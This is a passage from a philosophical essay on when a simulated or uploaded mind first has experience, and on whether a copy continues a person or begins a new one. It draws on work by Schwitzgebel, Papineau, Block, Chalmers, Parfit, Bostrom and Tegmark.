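If experience requires a run, she has no experience during that year, because the computer is only storing her state. But she experiences no gap. Shorter pauses occur in any digital simulation. At an hour per simulated second, each of the 10,000 steps takes 0.36 seconds of host time, and an ordinary computer also interrupts its programs many times a second to do other work. If a long enough pause could damage an experience, there would have to be a length at which the damage started, and no length seems special. So anyone who thinks an ordinary digital simulation is conscious has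 good reason to think pauses don't matter. Someone who ties experience to the brain's electromagnetic field can disagree, because a field exists in host time and a pause would interrupt it.

A pause makes the first experience harder to date in host time. For example, a computer might stop at step 600 of an experience that needs 1,000 steps. On the waltz view, the experience has already begun if someone restarts the machine next year, but not if someone wipes the memory instead. It is odd for a fact about this year's experience to depend on what someone does next year. The kettle view avoids this because the whole experience happens next year, after the restart. On either view, the pause doesn't change when the experience begins in simulated time.

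### Steps in different places

*Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* considers frames on separate disks in different galaxies, which spread the steps out in space as a pause does in time. The author objects that data so far apart would not be related in any way, and asks whether one piece of data could then belong to several minds at once.

This trouble arises because the frames on the disks don't produce one another, which was already true when they were all on the same disk. Distance alone doesn't prevent a run. Suppose a computer in Lagos calculates one step of Alice's life and sends the result to Lima, where another computer calculates the next step and sends it back. This is a run, though a slower one, because each state still produces the next, and an error in Lagos would affect what happens in Lima.

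The forum author has a good reply to this emphasis on calculation. The rule that updates the grid is very simple and has little to do with biology, so it seems odd that a mind should need somebody to apply it. And if applying it does matter, someone could record every transistor in the computer while it applied the rule, then play that recording back on a larger machine. But this would still be a replay, because the larger machine would read each transistor's state from a file, and the transistors would no longer affect one another. The rule's simplicity isn't a serious problem either, because the laws of physics are also simple compared with a brain, and neurons affect one another only by following them.

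### Copies and relativity

If an engineer saves Alice's state and starts it on two computers, the same simulated second happens twice in host time. Knight (2025), in *The Incompatibility of Special Relativity and Conscious State Duplication*, argues that nobody could copy a lasting person's conscious states in this way. He derives a contradiction from three assumptions:

- Some physical state is enough by itself to produce Alice's conscious state.
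- Any conscious state that this physical state goes on to produce will also be Alice's.
- Someone could create the same physical state elsewhere without stopping other instances of it from developing.

In a thought experiment, two copies of Alice are in intergalactic space with their eyes closed, too far apart for any signal to pass between them during the experiment. They open their eyes and see different things. Under the assumptions, each copy is Alice, which raises the question of what Alice sees.

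Knight rules out every answer. The subject must see at least one view, because each physical state is enough to produce an experience. She can't see both, because what happens in one place can't depend on what happens in the other. And she can't see just one, because nothing could determine which one. The order in which the copies came into existence couldn't determine it, since according to special relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about the order of two such distant events and all be right.

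Knight gives a similar argument for copies made one after the other. They start in the same conscious state, so Alice must experience both as happening "now" and therefore simultaneously. What she experienced during the first would then depend on whether anyone later made the second. He concludes that either conscious states can't be copied or they don't belong to a lasting person, and that in either case nobody will ever upload him to a computer.

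The argument fails where it rules out both views. No single experience could contain the two views, but the physical state in each place could produce its own experience. The second assumption then implies that both experiences belong to Alice. That is strange, but philosophers had already raised this problem about personal identity with stories about divided brains on Earth. Relativity adds little to the argument, and Knight concedes that the analysis need not depend on it. His argument about successive copies also treats the feeling of "now" as if it fixed a time, but the same feeling can occur at different times.

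Even a sound version of the argument would not show that the simulated Alice feels nothing, because Knight allows that a computer could be conscious without a lasting identity. Relativity does matter for dating her beginning, though, because if two distant computers start the same simulation, there may be no fact about which produced the first experience.

### Heaps of sand

In 2012, a commenter named Manfred replied that the six-part question requires more precision than ordinary concepts have. He mentioned the *sorites paradox*. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap seems to leave a heap. If it always does, removing grains one at a time will eventually leave a heap of one grain. His explanation was that people reason about typical cases and are very bad at finding the boundaries of their categories. He predicted that people who heard the six questions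 in the opposite order would, on average, put the boundary in a different place.

The original poster objected, in a comment later withdrawn, that the rule about removing grains is plainly false, like a rule that you will still have money in your pocket however much you spend. Manfred agreed that it was false, but asked for an example of a heap that stops being a heap when it loses one grain. Yobbobandana suggested four grains stacked in a pyramid, because if you take one away, nothing rests on top of anything else. This answer depends on how you define a heap, and someone else could reasonably insist that a heap has to be bigger.

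Nobody in the thread tested the prediction about order, though it is plausible. Someone who starts with the living brain and works backwards may still say yes at the computer, while someone who starts with the pencil line may still say no there. But this would only show that people's judgements are unstable. The question could still have a definite answer, just as a parcel has a definite weight even if people's guesses about it depend on what they have just lifted.

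The six moments also don't fit the paradox of the heap well, because the paradox depends on differences as small as one grain, and a sheet of paper differs from a running computer by much more than that. The small differences are within the moments, such as between 999 and 1,000 steps at moment 4, or between one neuron and the next as the engineer connects them at moment 6.

There are three main explanations of why such boundaries are hard to find. One is that our words are vague. Nobody has decided how many grains "heap" requires, so some cases have no answer. If the start of Alice's experience is vague only in this way, we could choose a definition without missing any fact. Another is that our knowledge is limited. Timothy Williamson holds that there is an exact boundary but we can't know where it is. If so, there is a first step at which Alice feels something, and we will never find it.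 The third is that the world itself is vague, as some people think about the edge of a cloud, so there would be no exact boundary to describe even in a perfect language. In that case, at some steps it is indeterminate in reality whether Alice feels anything.

### In-between cases

Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *Borderline consciousness* that experience has borderline cases, in which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that there is something it is like to be a creature. Dim or confused experience is not borderline in this sense, because someone who wakes up unsure where they are definitely feels something.

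He argues by elimination from four options: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, an exact line separates conscious things from the rest, or there are borderline cases. He finds the first two very counterintuitive, and notes that even most panpsychists must choose between the last two. If every electron is conscious, they still have to say which collections of particles are conscious as well.

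He argues against an exact line on the grounds that scientific theories base consciousness on things that come in degrees. Global workspace theory, for example, gives no reason to say that consciousness begins once a piece of information has reached some exact number of brain systems, or after some exact length of time.

A gradual cause can have a sudden effect, as when cooling water freezes or an overloaded beam snaps. Schwitzgebel replies that many things change together when water freezes. For example, you can now cut a block out of it or rest a coin on it. If consciousness always switched on like this, then memory, attention and behaviour should change at the same moment, and the evidence from sleep, anaesthesia and animals doesn't support that. If consciousness could switch on without changing them, it would make hardly any difference to anything. Even water takes some time to freeze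 if you look closely enough.

The first experience might instead be so slight that nothing else has to change with it, just as having a penny rather than no money makes little practical difference. Schwitzgebel asks which animal would have so little consciousness. If a lizard is conscious at all, it probably has a good deal of visual experience, because it can respond to complicated sights. He thinks the same is true of ants and snails. To find a creature with so little experience, we would have to consider systems so simple that calling them conscious would bring us close to panpsychism.

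The penny analogy fits Alice even less well, because an embryo's brain develops gradually, while the computer has a complete adult state before it takes its first step. If she starts awake, her first experience should include sights, sounds and a sense of her own past. Only the length of the run grows gradually. It grows in whole steps, but that doesn't make the boundary sharp, just as a heap of sand has no sharp minimum size even though sand comes in whole grains. Each step also takes some host time, because the computer has to update billions of values and every transistor takes a moment to switch.

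In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel extends the argument to AI. Global workspace theorists say "ignition" happens when information suddenly becomes available throughout the brain. An artificial system could make information available to only some of its parts, so he thinks there might be half-ignitions that are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious. Someone running Alice could deliberately produce a half-ignition by cutting some of her simulated connections.

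If there are borderline cases, they also weaken Chalmers's fading argument, because a headache might go through a stage where it is neither definitely there nor definitely gone, without ever becoming a mere twinge.

### Whether the light is either on or off

Many philosophers find borderline consciousness impossible to conceive. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon compares consciousness to a light, which can be bright or dim but is on if it gives any light at all. He accepts that it can be unclear whether someone was conscious for most of an hour, but denies that it can be unclear whether they are conscious at a given moment. If he is right, and an experience needs some minimum number of steps, that minimum must be exact.

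Michael Antony defends the same conclusion in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague* (2008). As Schwitzgebel explains the argument, we can conceive of borderline baldness because we can imagine a row of people with less and less hair. To conceive of borderline consciousness, we would need something that varies in the same way. Having a point of view can't fill that role, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. Amounts of brain activity can't either, because the idea that consciousness is brain activity isn't part of our ordinary concept of consciousness.

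Simon thinks this argument needs repair and offers a different one. He holds that every borderline case has a description that shows competent speakers why it is borderline. For example, being 5 feet 10 inches tall shows why a man is a borderline case of "tall" among ordinary European men. But if zombies are conceivable, no physical description can do this for consciousness, because we can always conceive of the description being true while nobody feels anything. Descriptions of experience don't help either. Someone listening to fainter and fainter sounds might become unsure whether they heard one, but there could still be an exact point at which they stopped hearing anything. Simon's one exception is that future concepts of the inner nature of matter might let us describe borderline cases.

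Schwitzgebel replies that these arguments reveal limits in our concept of consciousness, not in consciousness itself. In 1500, people knew little about what makes something gold or alive, but they still used the words for real things. They might have expected gold to shade gradually into lead and life to have a sharp boundary, but gold turned out to have the sharper boundary. He also thinks it is unfair to ask what a borderline state would feel like, because there is nothing it definitely feels like. Similarly, a filter that showed only the definitely bald people in a crowd would hide any borderline cases, even if the crowd contained some.

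This is a good answer to the complaint about imagination, but Schwitzgebel's argument assumes a broadly scientific picture, in which physical or functional processes that come in degrees give rise to consciousness without any sharp break. Antony (2006), in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, argued that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp, and correctly so, then common versions of several familiar theories, including the identity theory, are false. So the two largely agree that these theories imply vagueness, and someone who is certain that consciousness is sharp can treat this as a reason to reject them.

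### A whole life left undecided

David Papineau, a physicalist, thinks the question could lack an answer for a different reason. In humans, several physical properties always occur together, such as a type of neural activity and its causal role, and he holds that our word "conscious" doesn't single out one of them. Citing Ned Block, he compares it to an old Inuit word for whale oil. Traders later brought a petroleum product that looked and worked the same. If the word meant oil from whales, it didn't apply to the new product, but if it meant anything with that appearance and use, it did. Papineau thinks there is probably no answer to which of these the word meant.

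At moment 4, the computer may have the causal role without the neural activity. If Papineau is right, there may be no fact about whether Alice is conscious at any point in her simulated life, however long the computer runs. At moment 6 both properties are present again, so she is definitely conscious. Schwitzgebel's borderline cases would normally blur only the beginning and end of a conscious run, whereas this indeterminacy could cover all of it. Chin defends a view close to Papineau's in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness* (2015).

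Antony argues in *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) that Papineau's argument doesn't establish its conclusion. Schwitzgebel is also doubtful, because he thinks "conscious" refers to an obvious property that sights, pains and thoughts share, so it is fairly clear what kind of property we mean.

The comparison with whale oil is also incomplete. Someone who knows what the petroleum is made of and how it burns isn't missing anything about it, even if the old word neither applies nor fails to apply. But knowing the same kind of facts about Alice still seems to leave open whether her tooth hurts. Papineau himself writes that it isn't vague how things are for a silicon duplicate of a person. It is hard to see how that could be definite if nothing settles whether the duplicate has experience. A physicalist could reply that the question about Alice's tooth only seems open because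 we think about pain by imagining it from the inside.

Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, treats cases like this as a problem about knowledge. His example is Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*. Pautz and Stoljar, in *Introduction*, quote his stipulation that Data matches us functionally, but only superficially. Roughly, Data's beliefs and pains cause one another and his behaviour as ours do, but the machinery underneath is different.

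Block divides philosophers into deflationists, who analyse consciousness in terms such as function or representation, and phenomenal realists, who think consciousness is real and reject such analyses. A deflationist can find out whether Data is conscious by checking whether he fits the analysis. A phenomenal realist who also thinks that consciousness has some physical or functional nature has no such analysis to check. Human beings are the clear examples of consciousness, and Data shares only some of their properties, so it is unclear what could be a reason for deciding either way. Block calls this the *harder problem* and describes it as more epistemological than the hard problem. It is closely tied to knowledge of other minds, whereas the hard problem could trouble someone who had no idea that other people existed.

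The simulated Alice is more like a human than Data is, because the computer reproduces how her neurons affect one another and not just how her mental states are related in everyday terms. But its hardware is still very different from a brain, so the question of whether she is conscious remains. On Papineau's view, there may be no fact that answers it. Block's problem is that even if there were a fact, we might have no reason to believe one answer over the other.

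### Why dualists need an exact start

A physicalist can know everything the computer does at step 700 and still call it a borderline case of experience. No fact is missing, just as no fact about the grains is missing when a pile is a borderline heap. For a property dualist, knowing everything the computer does still leaves open whether something extra is present.

That extra thing can't easily be half present. Suppose that every experience is a basic property of nature, that no physical property is an experience, and that every basic property is either physical or an experience. Being basic doesn't seem to be a matter of degree, so any property Alice has at a given step is either definitely an experience or definitely not one. On this view, her first experience begins at an exact moment, perhaps between the switching of one transistor and the next.

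The main difference between the two camps on the timing of a mind may be whether its start can be vague. Physicalists and dualists who accept the same bridging principle can give the same rough date, but only physicalists can comfortably say that no exact date exists. Physicalists can also accept a sharp start, which integrated information theory implies in principle because it compares exact amounts of integration.

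Some philosophers avoid an exact beginning by denying that experience begins at all. Philip Goff rejects borderline cases of consciousness and adopts panpsychism. Michael Tye, who used to defend the vagueness of consciousness, moved in the same direction in *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*. He now thinks borderline cases make no sense, but he sees no sharp line in nature either, so he concludes that the basic constituents of matter are already conscious. As Schwitzgebel explains, Tye calls this basic property consciousness\*. It is sharp and all matter has it, but it can still be vague whether matter has the arrangement that makes an animal conscious. Alice's beginning could be vague in the same way. Schwitzgebel objects that Tye has added a new basic property to the world to satisfy a conceivability test that we have no good reason to accept.

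A dualist who wants experience to have a beginning could propose a law under which experience varies in strength. Let *x* be the physical quantity on which experience depends, and let the strength of the experience be zero up to some value *x*<sub>0</sub> and *x* − *x*<sub>0</sub> above it. The strength then rises continuously from zero, which answers Chalmers's complaint about sudden jumps. But *x*<sub>0</sub> is still an exact boundary. As Simon says about the light, it can be fully true that there is an experience even when the experience is weak. If the dualist removes the boundary by making the strength equal to *x*, anything with any *x* has some experience, and we are close to panpsychism again.

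The law might also involve chance, with each step having a certain probability of producing the first experience, as an atom has a certain probability of decaying in the next second. Experience would begin at an exact step, but nobody could predict which one. Or the dualist could accept a sharp threshold. Nature has some sharp distinctions. Schwitzgebel's example is an electron, which, leaving aside quantum superpositions, is either in its lowest energy state or not. A law that starts experience at exactly the thousandth step would be surprising but not contradictory.

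A property dualist can also accept that it is vague whether an experience is Alice's without accepting that it is vague whether there is an experience. Suppose the first experience in the computer is a flash of pain at an exact instant, before any memory or thought has had any effect. There might be no definite answer to whether the pain was Alice's, because nobody has had to decide how much of a person's mental life must be going on before an experience counts as hers. A substance dualist who identifies Alice with an indivisible soul can't say this, because the pain either belonged to that soul or didn't.

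## New person, continued person or copy

You have a first experience every morning when you wake, and nobody thinks a new person begins each time. So even if we knew the exact step at which the computer at moment 4 first produced an experience, we wouldn't know whether a new person had begun or an existing one had woken up. That depends on where the record came from and on what makes a later person the same as an earlier one.

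Consider two records. One comes from Ruth, who died a century ago just as a scanner recorded the state of her brain. The other describes Alice, whom somebody invented. To set aside doubts about consciousness, suppose that the computer, the android and the biological brain all have experiences once they are running. (The android's turn comes when it wakes, not at moment 5.)

The engineers could use either record in two ways. In a *relay*, the android continues from the computer's last state and the brain from the android's. The engineers switch each one off before starting the next. In a *parallel start*, they start all three at the same time from the same record.

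### Psychological continuity

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers writing on personal identity since the early twentieth century have held that a person continues to exist through psychological continuity. Roughly, a later person is you if a chain of causes links her beliefs, memories and plans to yours. On this view, a stranger whose memories matched yours by chance would not be you.

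Ruth's mental states caused those of the person in the computer, through a scan and a pencil line. Philosophers disagree about whether that is the right kind of causal link for her to survive. Sydney Shoemaker thinks you could move to another brain if someone copied your brain's contents onto it, while Peter Unger thinks you couldn't. If Shoemaker is right, Ruth wakes at moment 4, and no new person comes into existence then or later in the relay. If Unger is right, Ruth stays dead and the person in the computer is someone new.

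A parallel start is harder, because one woman can't be identical to three different people. The usual solution is that a later person is you only if nobody else is continuous with you at that time. On this *non-branching* view, Ruth never wakes and three new people begin. This is odd, because starting only the computer would have brought her back. David Lewis held instead that people who later separate were already distinct, like roads that share a stretch before they fork. Three people would then have shared Ruth's whole life without noticing, and their number would depend on what engineers did a century later.

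Alice has no earlier life to continue. In the relay, she begins when the computer starts and goes on as the android and then as the brain. If all three start in parallel, there are three people.

This view also has to explain what happened to Ruth during her century on paper. It is better to say that her existence was interrupted than that she continued as a sleeper does. People keep their beliefs while they are fast asleep, so continuity doesn't require consciousness. But if Ruth's beliefs persisted in the line in the same way, then Alice's line had beliefs too, and Alice existed at moment 1. A sleeper's beliefs can still affect what she does if a noise wakes her, whereas marks on paper do nothing until somebody builds a machine to use them.

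### Bodies and animals

Animalists think that human people are organisms, so no record could bring Ruth back. Their view still allows for people who aren't organisms, such as intelligent robots. The person in the computer could therefore be someone new. If such people last only as long as their machines, the android is a second new person and the biological human a third. It makes no difference whether the record describes Ruth or Alice. As *Personal Identity and Uploading* (Walker, 2011) puts it, someone who has just come out of a replicator is "only a few minutes old", whatever she remembers.

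An animal can also begin to exist before its first experience, as an embryo does. Suppose the engineer at moment 6 grows a living human body and, a month later, sets its synapses to match the record. This gives the month-old organism a set of memories but does not create a new animal.

Walker objects to views of this kind with a story about aliens who replace everyone's body each night with an exact copy. If survival requires the same body, everyone in the story has existed only since the previous night. Walker thinks, probably rightly, that most people who learned of the replacements would still conclude that they had existed for years. But Alice would be just as sure of this on waking, so the conviction is weak evidence.

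### Whether a copy could be the original

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, gives arguments for and against the view that an upload is the original person. In the argument against, a scanner leaves Dave unharmed and a computer runs the resulting upload, DigiDave. It is natural to say that Dave is still the man with the body, so DigiDave is somebody else. If so, it is hard to see how killing Dave could turn DigiDave into him. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) replies that we can infer nothing about identity from the mere possibility of leaving the original alive, since the upload has no connection with the brain left behind.

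On the other side, surgeons could replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with silicon each month for 100 months. Dave seems to survive each step, and therefore the whole series. The surgeons could work faster and faster until they replaced everything at once. Chalmers leans towards thinking that Dave would survive even that, but says he would hesitate before trying it. In a 2009 survey he cites, 38 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive teletransportation, which rebuilds the body from new matter, while 31 per cent favoured the view that they die.

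In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) objects that replacing a brain piece by piece isn't uploading, just as replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit isn't faxing it. This matters for Ruth because every transfer in her story uses a stored record rather than gradual replacement.

Goldwater argues that a mind could survive uploading only if it were an abstract object, like a novel. Every copy of a novel is equally that novel, whereas a perfect copy of a painting is still a copy. If people are like novels, there is only one Ruth, however many machines run her. Goldwater takes no position on whether people are like this. If they are, moment 2 takes on a new importance. A novel exists once its author has worked it out, even if nobody reads it, so Alice could exist before anyone had any of her experiences.

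But copies of a novel stay alike because nobody adds to them, whereas copies of a person can diverge. After a year, the android might have married and the woman in the computer might have learned Greek. Walker distinguishes the *token*, the particular individual, from the *type*, which she shares with her copies. He accepts that uploading doesn't preserve the token but thinks it preserves the type. A person who cares about surviving can then ask which of the two she wants to preserve.

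### Parfit's answer

Derek Parfit thought that psychological connection to a future person matters more than identity. He accepted the non-branching view, so for him none of the three women is Ruth if they start in parallel. But each has the psychological relation to her that makes ordinary survival worth wanting. *Replication Ethics* (2017) quotes his remark that "Two does not equal zero", meaning that having two successors is very different from having none.

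On this view, once we know how the three women's minds depend on Ruth's, there is no deeper fact about whether Ruth is really there. Alice's first run is simpler because there is no earlier person who might have survived.

In Parfit's view, survival in the strict sense matters only if identity is a further fact beyond psychological and physical continuity. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism*, a 2024 article in *Philosophy*, turns this into a problem for people who hope to live on by uploading. They want to survive because they think of identity as a further fact, but they believe uploading would work because they think of it as a pattern.

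### Souls and further facts

If identity is a further fact beyond physical and psychological continuity, then with the same record, the person in the computer could be Ruth or someone new. Ruth's soul might move to the computer, or the computer might receive a new one. Some philosophers hold a similar position without appealing to souls. They think physical and psychological continuity are evidence that someone has survived but don't guarantee it.

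The table counts everyone in the story, including Ruth, and assumes that a soul can join only one body at a time.

| What makes someone the same person | Ruth, relay | Ruth, parallel start | Alice, relay | Alice, parallel start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity without branching (including Parfit) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Psychological continuity with overlapping people | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
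| The same body, organism or machine | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| The same abstract mind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A soul or other further fact | 1 to 4 | 3 or 4 | 1 to 3 | 3 |

Only the view in the last row clearly conflicts with physicalism, because it allows two physically identical worlds to differ in whether Ruth or a stranger woke up. But people can believe in irreducible qualia without accepting that view. Chalmers, for example, is a property dualist about experience, and he finds the psychological view of survival more attractive than the biological one.

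Physicalism also does not guarantee that a record could bring Ruth back. Kent notes that if someone's identity depends on her precise quantum state, the no-cloning theorem prevents replication, because no process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. He adds that a dualist might think replication breaks the link between mind and body and produces zombies, in which case the table's count of people is too high.

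### Memories of a childhood that never happened

Suppose Alice wakes at an apparent age of forty and remembers blowing out the candles on her tenth birthday. Her designer could hardly have avoided giving her memories like this. Earlier events shape an adult's brain, and her vocabulary, habits and fears are traces of those events, as her memories are. To make a normal adult, the designer has to choose a brain state that a childhood could have produced, so no one could tell from that state alone whether the childhood took place.

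The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a duplicating machine that creates the same difficulty for real people. You step into a box and briefly fall unconscious. Two people then wake in identical boxes. Both remember your life, though only one lived it, and neither can tell whether she is the original or the duplicate.

Some philosophers call a state *quasi-memory* if it is just like a memory except that the original experience may have been somebody else's. If the woman in the computer isn't Ruth, she quasi-remembers Ruth's tenth birthday. If Alice's designer put the state together directly, Alice doesn't even quasi-remember her own tenth birthday, because nobody ever had that experience. Her apparent memories then don't connect her to any earlier person, so they give no reason to think she began before the first run.

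If the designer computed Alice's childhood at moment 2 instead, anyone who thinks a run is enough for experience should say that somebody did enjoy that birthday. Anyone who also accepts the pencil line as the right kind of causal link should say that Alice began at moment 2. She would remember correctly how the party felt, but she would be wrong to think there had been a cake, which was only part of the calculation. Her beginning would be earlier because of that run and not because of her memories, which would be the same without it.

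### Two brains and one experience

If the three minds start in parallel and receive identical inputs, they might go through identical states for a while. This raises the question of how many experiences occur, which is separate from the question of who has them. Bostrom (2006) asks in *Quantity of experience* whether two brains in the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first answer *Duplication* and the second *Unification*.

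He treats this as separate from personal identity, since one person might have two identical experiences, or two people might share a single experience. *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States* (2020) rules out the second possibility by definition. At this stage he assumes only that the mental depends on the physical. A property dualist can accept that assumption, but a dualist who thinks God decides case by case which bodies have minds can't.

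Bostrom gives several reasons for accepting Duplication. One is ethical, since copying a brain in severe pain seems to add to the pain. Another comes from cosmology. If the universe is infinite, chance will almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so on Unification nothing we do could cause an experience that wouldn't have occurred anyway.

He also argues that Unification would undermine scientific evidence in such a universe. Suppose the background radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. Most observers who measure it will read 2.7, and a few with faulty instruments will read 3.1. A reading of 2.7 is good evidence because it is much more common if the temperature is 2.7. But if identical experiences count only once, each possible experience of either reading occurs exactly once whatever the true temperature, so observers could not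 use their readings to infer it.

Finally, under Unification, whether your brain produces experience depends on remote events. It might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state that has never occurred anywhere else, and stop at 10:34, when its states are no longer unique.

Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom found. Zuboff imagined swapping two identical brains piece by piece until they had changed places, and inferred that you must have been both brains all along. Bostrom replies that there are two experiences at every stage of the swap, whichever brain we call yours.

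These arguments make Unification very unattractive, though they don't prove it false. Its defenders could say that a single experience counts for more when more brains support it. That would preserve the evidence about temperature, but the extra weight would then play the same role as a second experience.

### How one experience becomes two

Bostrom next assumes that a computer running a suitable program has experiences, and imagines splitting one in half. He starts with a copper wire carrying a signal and imagines a plane running lengthwise through it that no current happens to cross. Then he puts a thin sheet of insulation along the plane, cuts through the insulation, and moves the halves apart. If he does this to every component, one computer becomes two, both running the same program.

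Bostrom concludes that the second experience begins when insulation separates the two halves, because an imaginary plane between them can't change anything, and moving them apart once they already work separately shouldn't either. Before the insulation was added, current would have flowed around a blockage in one half by crossing into the other.

This conflicts with Maudlin's claim that an inert object can't change what a system experiences. No current was crossing the plane, so the signals are the same before and after, yet one experience has become two. Someone who thinks only actual activity matters must either locate the change elsewhere or say there were two experiences from the start.

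The division can also happen gradually, in two ways. In one, engineers might duplicate a single logic gate, then progressively longer stretches of circuit. One gate is too simple to produce any experience, but once a separate stretch is large enough to produce part of the experience by itself, that part occurs twice while the rest still occurs once.

Alternatively, they could put a leaky insulator that lets each signal across with some probability through the whole machine at once. This affects every part of the experience equally, and Bostrom suggests that the whole experience may then be duplicated to some degree, giving perhaps 1.78 experiences.

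### Fractions of an experience

Fractions can arise even with one computer. Bostrom describes an unreliable "and" gate that gives the right output with probability 0.99. If a program used such gates a thousand times, every output would be right in about one run in 23,000. In one of these lucky runs, the computer goes through exactly the same states as a reliable one would. Does that run produce the same experience?

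If a computer ran a mind's program on perfectly reliable gates, it would produce experience. If the gates' outputs were pure chance, the computer wouldn't be running the program, even if the outputs happened to match those of a real run. Bostrom thinks it implausible that experience disappears at some exact level of reliability in between. He suggests that the quantity of experience falls smoothly as the gates become less reliable, so a moderately unreliable computer might produce 0.85 of a mind, and two of them 1.7. These figures are only illustrations, since he gives no formula for calculating the quantity of experience from the gates' reliability.

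If the quantity of a pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3, it hurts just as much, but Bostrom says there is less of it, in the same sense as when only one of two people is still in pain. This is harder to accept for fractions than for whole numbers, because we can say which of the two people stopped hurting, but nobody stops hurting when the quantity falls to 0.3.

Alternatively, there may be no definite answer to whether the unreliable computer runs the program. Bostrom replies that allowing fractional experiences could make our concept of a mind more precise in such cases. He adds that fractional experiences are compatible with a sharp line between having experience and having none, because a system that definitely has some could still have more or less of it. So dualists who reject borderline experiences could accept fractional ones.

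Bostrom also uses the idea of fractional quantities of experience against Chalmers's fading-qualia argument. As chips replace Joe's neurons, the quantity of his experience could shrink while red still looked as bright to him and his headaches still throbbed, so he would not be mistaken about how anything felt. This shows that Chalmers overlooked one way experience could fade. But Bostrom's fractions come from unreliable or partly separated components, and Joe's chips are neither, so we would need some other reason to think that his experience was shrinking.

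### Running the record again

Suppose the computer runs Alice's record for one simulated day on Monday. On Tuesday the engineers start it again from the same state, with the same inputs, and it goes through the same steps. On Duplication, there is a second day of experience exactly like the first. On Unification, Tuesday adds nothing, because all its states have already occurred. (If Tuesday's process were only a replay, it would add something only on views that allow experience in replays.)

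Unification can therefore change the answer to the six-part question. If the drawer had already run Alice's life at moment 2, an identical run at moment 4 would add no experience. Anyone who accepts Unification would have to check the rest of history for identical runs before dating Alice's first experience.

Duplication doesn't settle whether a second person begins on Tuesday. On the psychological view, Tuesday's Alice is someone new, because she inherits nothing from Monday's Alice and no earlier person links them. If the record were Ruth's, both runs would continue the same earlier woman, and Ruth would live the same day twice. If people in machines last as long as their machines, Tuesday's Alice is the same person as Monday's and has forgotten Monday.

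## Whether coming into existence adds anything to the physics

Someone who watched Alice's whole story, from the first pencil mark to the living brain, could list every physical event in it. One commenter on *The "Scary problem of Qualia"* thought such a list would leave nothing out. The commenter wrote that also asking when Alice came into existence assumes "some kind of magical reality juice beyond physics and logic".

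### The charge of an extra ingredient

The charge is easier to assess as an argument:

1. The list contains every mark, voltage and nerve impulse.
2. The sentence "and then a person came into existence" either restates part of the list or adds something to it.
3. People who know the whole list still ask which of the six moments made the sentence true, so they can't think it merely restates the list.
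4. They must therefore think it adds something, and the only candidate is qualia or an equivalent.

The commenter supported this with odd cases. If you find a conscious being in a simple piece of mathematics, such as a cellular automaton, when did she begin to exist? If you shut down the computer running it because you see she is about to be tortured, do you prevent the torture or only stop watching it?

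DaFranker takes "come into existence" to mean having a first experience, which is clear enough but doesn't settle whether experience is something beyond the list. Dualists think it is, so they can accept the commenter's conclusion, while physicalists have to find a mistake in the argument.

### Storms and heat

The mistake is in step 3. If we had a complete list of what every air molecule over the Atlantic did last week, the sentence "a tropical storm formed on Tuesday" would add nothing to it, but the sentence could still be true and give a date. Forecasters date a tropical storm from when its sustained winds reach about 63 kilometres an hour. Someone who had the list but didn't know this rule could still ask when the storm formed. A physicalist can likewise say that people who know all the events still ask when Alice began because they don't know the bridging principle that specifies which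 events "Alice began" summarises.

*Reductive Reference*, an essay on reductionism, describes our concepts as a map with many levels, on which "hand" and "finger" appear separately, although reality has only one level. One of its examples is heat. Sadi Carnot worked out a forerunner of the second law of thermodynamics while thinking of heat as a fluid that flows from hot things to cold ones. Physicists later explained heat as the motion of particles instead, but nobody concluded that fires weren't hot. Similarly, "coming into existence" could turn out to add nothing to the physics, and it could still be true that a mind came into existence.

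The comparison isn't perfect. Once you know the rule for storms and the speed of the wind, you can't sensibly wonder whether there was really a storm. But many people who know everything the computer does at moment 4 still wonder whether anybody is there. Dualists take this as a sign that something is missing from the list, while physicalists put it down to the way we think about experience. The charge doesn't help decide between them, but it succeeds against a physicalist who has settled on a bridging principle, agrees that the computer satisfies it, and still asks whether Alice has *really* begun.

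The being in the cellular automaton raises a different problem. If having the right structure is enough for a mind, that structure may not need a physical event to bring it about, in which case there would be no time at which the mind came into existence.

### When the integers began

In *Mathematical Consciousness*, Domenic starts with a running brain simulation, then replaces it with a replay from disk, then with the same numbers on paper, and finally with the first number alone. Having ruled out dualism, he sees no reason for consciousness to disappear at any step. One could then throw away the paper, since a number doesn't depend on being written down.

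A physicalist can refuse the first replacement because the loaded numbers no longer produce one another. But someone who accepts every step doesn't need to say when the mind came into existence. In the 2012 thread, someone replied to a question about timing by asking when the integers came into existence. The commenter Pentashagon answered the six-part question by saying that the person has always existed, and cited the physicist Max Tegmark.

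*The Mathematical Universe* (Tegmark, 2007) defines a mathematical structure as a set of abstract entities with relations between them. One example has two entities, 0 and 1, with the rules 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Even and odd numbers obey the same rules when you add them, so "even" and "odd" are other labels for the same two entities.

Tegmark assumes that a reality exists independently of human beings. A complete description of it would have to make sense to aliens or future computers that shared none of our concepts, so it couldn't rely on words like "particle" that already mean something to us. It could only list entities and their relations. Anything with such a description is, by his definition, a mathematical structure, so our universe is one. He then asks why this structure should exist and others not, and proposes that all of them exist equally. (Later in the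 paper he suggests a limit, to structures whose relations a computer could work out in a finite number of steps.)

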